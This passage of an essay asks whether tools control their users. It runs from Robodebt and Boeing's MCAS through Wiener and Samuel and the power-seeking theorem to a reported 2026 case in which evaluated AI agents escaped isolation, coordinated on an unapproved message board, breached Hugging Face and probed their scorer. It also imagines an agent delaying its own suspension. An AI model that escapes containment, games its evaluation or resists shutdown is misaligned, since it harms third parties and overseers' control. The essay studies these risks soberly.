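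Changing an aim to suit a tool can be sensible, since the company may save more on paperwork than it loses on lamps. Reverse adaptation is a problem when people wouldn't accept the new aim if asked directly, and historical examples seldom include a record of anyone asking. Winner's idea is therefore more useful for noticing such changes than for proving how common they are.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually clear case. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlements depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax office records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

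A simplified example shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned:

*B*(*x*) = max(0, 600 − 0.5*x*)

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims $600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income the benefit would be only $100, so the calculation finds an overpayment of

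13 × (600 − 100) = $6,500

although she owes nothing. The method gives the right answer only for people whose income is steady, and many people claim benefits because theirs isn't.

Officials had previously tended to check such mismatches with employers before demanding money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and if they did not, the average could still be used. Some frontline staff warned that the debts were wrong but still had to process them. The calculation determined what officials demanded and what many recipients paid, and neither group could easily refuse. The scheme also closely fits Winner's description, because it replaced the legal test of what a person had earned in each fortnight with one that officials could apply using the available data.

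A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even without hostile AI or a sudden technical advance. In this account, competition drives companies and other institutions to replace people with AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply. A company that refused to automate might lose its customers to one that did. People then have less influence over these institutions because they play a smaller part in them. For example, a government that depends on taxes from automated companies has less need to please workers.

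Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If the people in these teams defer heavily to the assistants and the teams still win, more of society's important work could reflect values that nobody in the team holds.

The argument is a forecast, and the conversation data don't confirm it, since severe cases were rare and concerned individuals rather than institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a serious gap because AI development depends on investors, power stations, chip factories and cooperative governments, and a society in which most people were losing income and influence might not sustain them. Voters could also intervene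 while they still had the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself says people can avoid this outcome, but only with substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

### Is the controller always another person?

One can object that a tool never controls anyone, because the controller is always another person who acts through it, such as an employer, a minister or a manufacturer. On this view, a clerk who can't pay an invoice until version A approves it is obeying the manager who installed version A.

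The objection is right about that clerk, and it is mostly right about Robodebt. Ministers and senior officials wanted to recover money and chose to make recipients prove they did not owe it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages would require a change in the law. When the government dropped the method in 2019, the false debts stopped. Blaming "the algorithm" would excuse the people who chose it and could have ended it at any time.

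Boeing is a harder case. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the US aviation regulator. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), competition from a new Airbus model had pressured Boeing to cut costs and stay on schedule. People were therefore responsible for MCAS, but nobody at Boeing was using it to control the plane when it pushed the nose down, because nobody there wanted that to happen or knew that it was happening.

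The objection is weaker still for deference and loss of skill. In Skitka's experiment, researchers deliberately wrote the false instructions, but in a real cockpit a false fire message can come from a broken sensor, even though everyone who made the system wanted it to be accurate. The Polish centres introduced their software to find more growths, and if it made doctors worse at finding them unaided, nobody intended that.

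A defender of the objection could correctly reply that people still made every decision along the way, but that doesn't mean anyone chose the outcome. Drivers can create a traffic jam that none of them chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process of this kind, in which each company chooses to automate but no one chooses the combined result. This is why Winner asked "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?" In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asks whether some conditions determine how a society operates regardless of who holds power.

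The system pushed back again five seconds after the pilots countered it, whatever word we use for that. Someone may still prefer to reserve "control" for beings with intentions and say that a tool only constrains people, as a wall does, but a wall doesn't push back again after someone moves it.

Winner's question suggests a practical test of whether the control would end if the person in charge changed their mind. Suppose a new finance director at the invoice company dislikes version A and tells the clerks to settle next month's invoices by hand. If they can, version A had only as much control as the previous director gave it. But if the experienced clerks have left and nobody else has ever matched a bill, the company has to keep using the script for now, whatever its director wants.

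## Whether tools that pursue goals could control their users

A company that has lost its experienced clerks may be unable to give up version A, even though version A does nothing to keep itself in use. A system that pursues a goal might act to stay in use if being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, argued in *Science* about whether machines could escape people's control in this way.

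### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce something nobody put into it, and that its makers cannot always step in and change what it does. Many people at the time denied the first claim and concluded that makers could always intervene. Wiener's evidence for the first claim was IBM's checkers program, written by Samuel. The program compared the games it had won with those it had lost and changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

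Wiener argued against the conclusion on the grounds that machines may act so fast that people understand what they are doing only long after they have finished. An off-switch is then of little use, because people don't know when to press it. He imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner could go bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

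Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He worried most about war, where a machine that learned from war games could win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

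Samuel's refutation appeared that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage but omits the words "Wiener to the contrary", which Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes. The passage's four premises hold up differently for a script than for a system trained by reward.

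| Samuel's premise | Version A (script) | Version E (agent trained by reward) |
|---|---|---|
| A machine isn't magic and has no will | True | True about magic; the danger Wiener described doesn't depend on a will |
| Nothing comes out that nobody put in | True of its rules, though their combined effect can surprise people | True only if "put in" covers effects of the training data and reward that nobody foresaw |
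| Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules | True | False if training leaves a tendency that the programmer didn't want |
| It does nothing until someone has told it how to proceed | True | False, because people tell it what to achieve and leave much of the "how" to the model |

Samuel could have defended the third premise by pointing out that people write the training procedure. In a sense, the agents that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' experiment did result from rules that programmers had specified. But by that reasoning, every result of training counts as the programmer's intention, even results the programmer would reject, so the premise is no longer reassuring.

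The four premises all hold for scripts, but even there they don't answer the bottle factory example, in which the program does exactly what the owner specified. Wiener's argument requires only that what people specify differs from what they want and that they are slow to notice, and neither condition depends on learning.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's late views as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. He had a point about the intervening years, when computers did far more good than harm. But he also noted that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952, partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain, and that Wiener hadn't foreseen how fast they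 would improve. If Wiener was calm because he expected computers to stay simple, their rapid improvement gave him reason to worry more.

### The argument in four premises

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend to seek power whatever they were trying to achieve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the underlying idea more generally in 2012, writing that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and the usual examples of such aims are staying in operation and acquiring resources.

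1. The system's goal differs from what its user wants.
2. Keeping its options open and avoiding interruption would serve that goal, as they would serve many others.
3. The system is able to act on this.
4. The user notices too late to stop it.

Suppose training has left version E with the goal of getting invoices settled, and the finance director plans to suspend it because it has been paying overcharges. Version E can't settle invoices while it is suspended. If it can read the director's email and has some way to delay the suspension, its goal gives it a reason to do so, even if it doesn't fear death or resent the director.

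Joe Carlsmith has developed a longer version of the argument, which ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of that version, Thorstad (2026) objects mainly that such a conclusion requires very strong premises. Much weaker premises are enough to conclude that an agent could delay its own suspension for a week.

### How different the goal has to be

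Premise 1 is almost trivially true if any difference counts. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. But Carlsmith's conclusion requires a system that either gives human disempowerment far too little weight or values something else enough to outweigh it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated such a system with a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that a system able to understand language wouldn't take an instruction so literally. He adds that most known cases of agents learning the wrong goal, such as the ones that hoarded keys, involve very simple systems, and that broad training should make large errors of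 this kind less likely.

This is a good objection to Russell's machine as an example, but it is weaker against version E. A model that can explain why a plan is wrong may still carry out a similar plan if training has rewarded it for doing so. GPT-4o was also answering a hypothetical question, with no tools and no reward at stake. Thorstad is right that nobody has demonstrated a mismatch large enough for catastrophe. A mismatch large enough to make an agent conceal a few overcharges is much more plausible, because a badly chosen reward is enough to produce it.

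### The theorem about keeping options open

For a long time the support for premise 2 was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical form. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward *R* in each, and defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there across many possible reward functions:

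POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total reward that the best policy would collect, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state, so it has the least power.

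The theorem compares how often each of two actions is best when the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options the other leads to, then the first action is best under at least as many shuffles as the second. The copy may involve different states as long as they connect in the same way, but no third action may lead to either set.

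A related result covers agents that maximise only their average reward over an unlimited time. Suppose an invoice agent can remain forever in any one of ten states, one of which is "switched off". Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to those states, only a tenth give "switched off" the highest reward. In the other nine-tenths, the best policy avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man, where a player who survives can reach thousands of final screens, compared with only one for a player who dies at once. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score.

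The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, that it acts optimally, that shutdown is a single state with no exit, and that every shuffle counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the first assumption fails in most real tasks, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely and conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking policies disempower anyone else.

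*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be switched among many goals. It also stresses that the original theorem covers most reward functions, not all, and notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. If he is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that training is likely to produce.

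### Objections to the theorem's use

Thorstad mainly objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a shuffled version of them. If version E's developers gave the highest reward to stopping when told, it would stop, even though most shuffles of its rewards would have made it carry on. A defender could answer that the number of such shuffles shows how easily developers might get the reward wrong. That would follow if developers picked rewards at random, but they choose them for a purpose and test the result.

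He also shows that the count depends heavily on how one draws the states. He replaces the single "switched off" state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. In the invoice example, suppose there are 90 such states beside the nine active ones. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in 90 of every 99 shuffles, or 91%, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to be harmless. Someone might object that a sensible agent would see the 90 states as one state under different names, but this objection relies on an assumption about what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

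Thorstad reports that a formal study by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, "Instrumental Divergence", also found that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options. Gallow denied that this leads naturally to disempowering people, because an agent that did so would have fewer others to interact with and might lose options as a result. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a drive to make them as secure as possible. Version E might prefer to remain able to settle invoices tomorrow without taking any steps to guarantee it.

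An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it reach its goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A trained agent may likewise have several tendencies. If training gave version E a strong tendency to settle invoices but also a tendency to avoid deceiving the staff, the second could determine what it does about the director's email.

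Despite these objections, premise 2 is still a reasonable warning about systems that pursue one goal single-mindedly and treat interruption as a loss, but it loses most of its value as a forecast. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular trained agent will resist being switched off, and I doubt that any count of possible goals could provide it.

### Whether limited permissions are enough

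Someone who finds premises 1 and 2 plausible can still reject premise 3. An agent that can only look up orders, write to suppliers and make payments within a limit has no way to stop its manager from switching it off, whatever its goal. This is the most useful reply in practice, because engineers can check which actions a tool allows without first determining the model's goal.

Wiener used slavery to illustrate the conflict between a tool's intelligence and its obedience. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Companies buy agents to handle cases that nobody planned for, and every tool they give an agent for this purpose also gives it another way to act against them. Even permission to write letters lets an agent ask a person to do what it can't do itself.

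Permissions also exist in software, and software has faults. Suppose an agent has only a one in a thousand chance of finding a way round its limits during a run. If 1,200 agents run independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a limit that holds in a few hundred tests may fail in heavy use. If the agents can communicate, the first to find a gap can tell the others.

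### Noticing in time

Premise 4 is Wiener's argument about speed, which also applies to systems without goals. In Průcha and colleagues' experiment, the script processed four invoices in 20 seconds and the agent took 203 seconds. At those rates, the script would process 43,200 invoices over an unattended 60-hour weekend and the agent about 4,260, so a faulty script can do more damage in that time.

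Version A can go wrong only by following steps that somebody wrote, so a programmer can list the payments to watch for as signs of a fault, but Version D may do something that nobody thought to list. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position.

Companies can shorten the delay with automatic stops that act as fast as the machine does. A cap on the total paid per day would stop both a faulty script and a deceptive agent. The cap would not prevent harms that the company doesn't measure, such as a misleading letter to a supplier.

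### The breach of Hugging Face

Events in 2026 allow a rough test of the four premises. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, though nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

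METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

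Premise 1 fits this account well. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could hack the targets in its test, but the agents went after the test itself. Premise 3 also fits, because the isolation failed. The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack had ended, which was too late to protect Hugging Face but still in time to contain the agents.

The evidence only partly supports premise 2. Knowing how a scorer works would help an agent with almost any scored task, so seeking that knowledge is a modest example of an aim that serves many goals. But Turner and colleagues' results concern options and shutdown, and the motive METR described was not to stay in operation or gain power over people.

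The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were alike and independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, but they may not have been alike, since models differ a good deal. The Next Web reported in September that in the institute's simulations an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3%. These simulations gave the models an opportunity to attack something, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave in routine work such as paying invoices.

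### Bad tests, reward-seeking or loss of control

One reading of these events is that people set up the tests badly, and there is good evidence for this. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it described as misconfigured, some as early as April. On this reading, the remedy is better isolation, and the agents' goals hardly matter.

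Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them. A configuration error becomes a breach when the software on the network is searching for ways to achieve a goal. Version A, which only compares invoices with orders, could run for years on the same misconfigured network without attacking anything.

METR's finding suggests a second reading, in which the agents were pursuing a score. Training by reward could produce this tendency, which explains their interest in the scorer better than a general wish for power would. However, investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, and a model's account of its reasons may not match what caused its behaviour. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into things was already part of their task, as it would not be in an accounts department.

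The third reading treats the breach as an early loss of control. Whether that is right depends on whose control is meant and over what period. In the sense used for MCAS and version A, tools control people when they determine what people do and people can't readily refuse. For a few days in July, Hugging Face had to deal with an attack it hadn't agreed to and nobody at OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI lost control of its agents during that time, but the agents never controlled OpenAI, which contained them once it knew what they had done.

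I think the second reading is the most likely, and that the first explains why the damage reached a real company. To establish a stronger version of the third, investigators would need to find agents that tried to prevent people from stopping them and succeeded for a significant time.

The developers' response also counts against the stronger version, because the systems stopped when the people in charge changed their minds, which is the test Winner's question suggested. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. When another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and most tool use for its most capable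 models.

In each case, people could stop the agents because someone had found out what they were doing. In July, OpenAI took a week to find out, and the first public sign of trouble came from the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.
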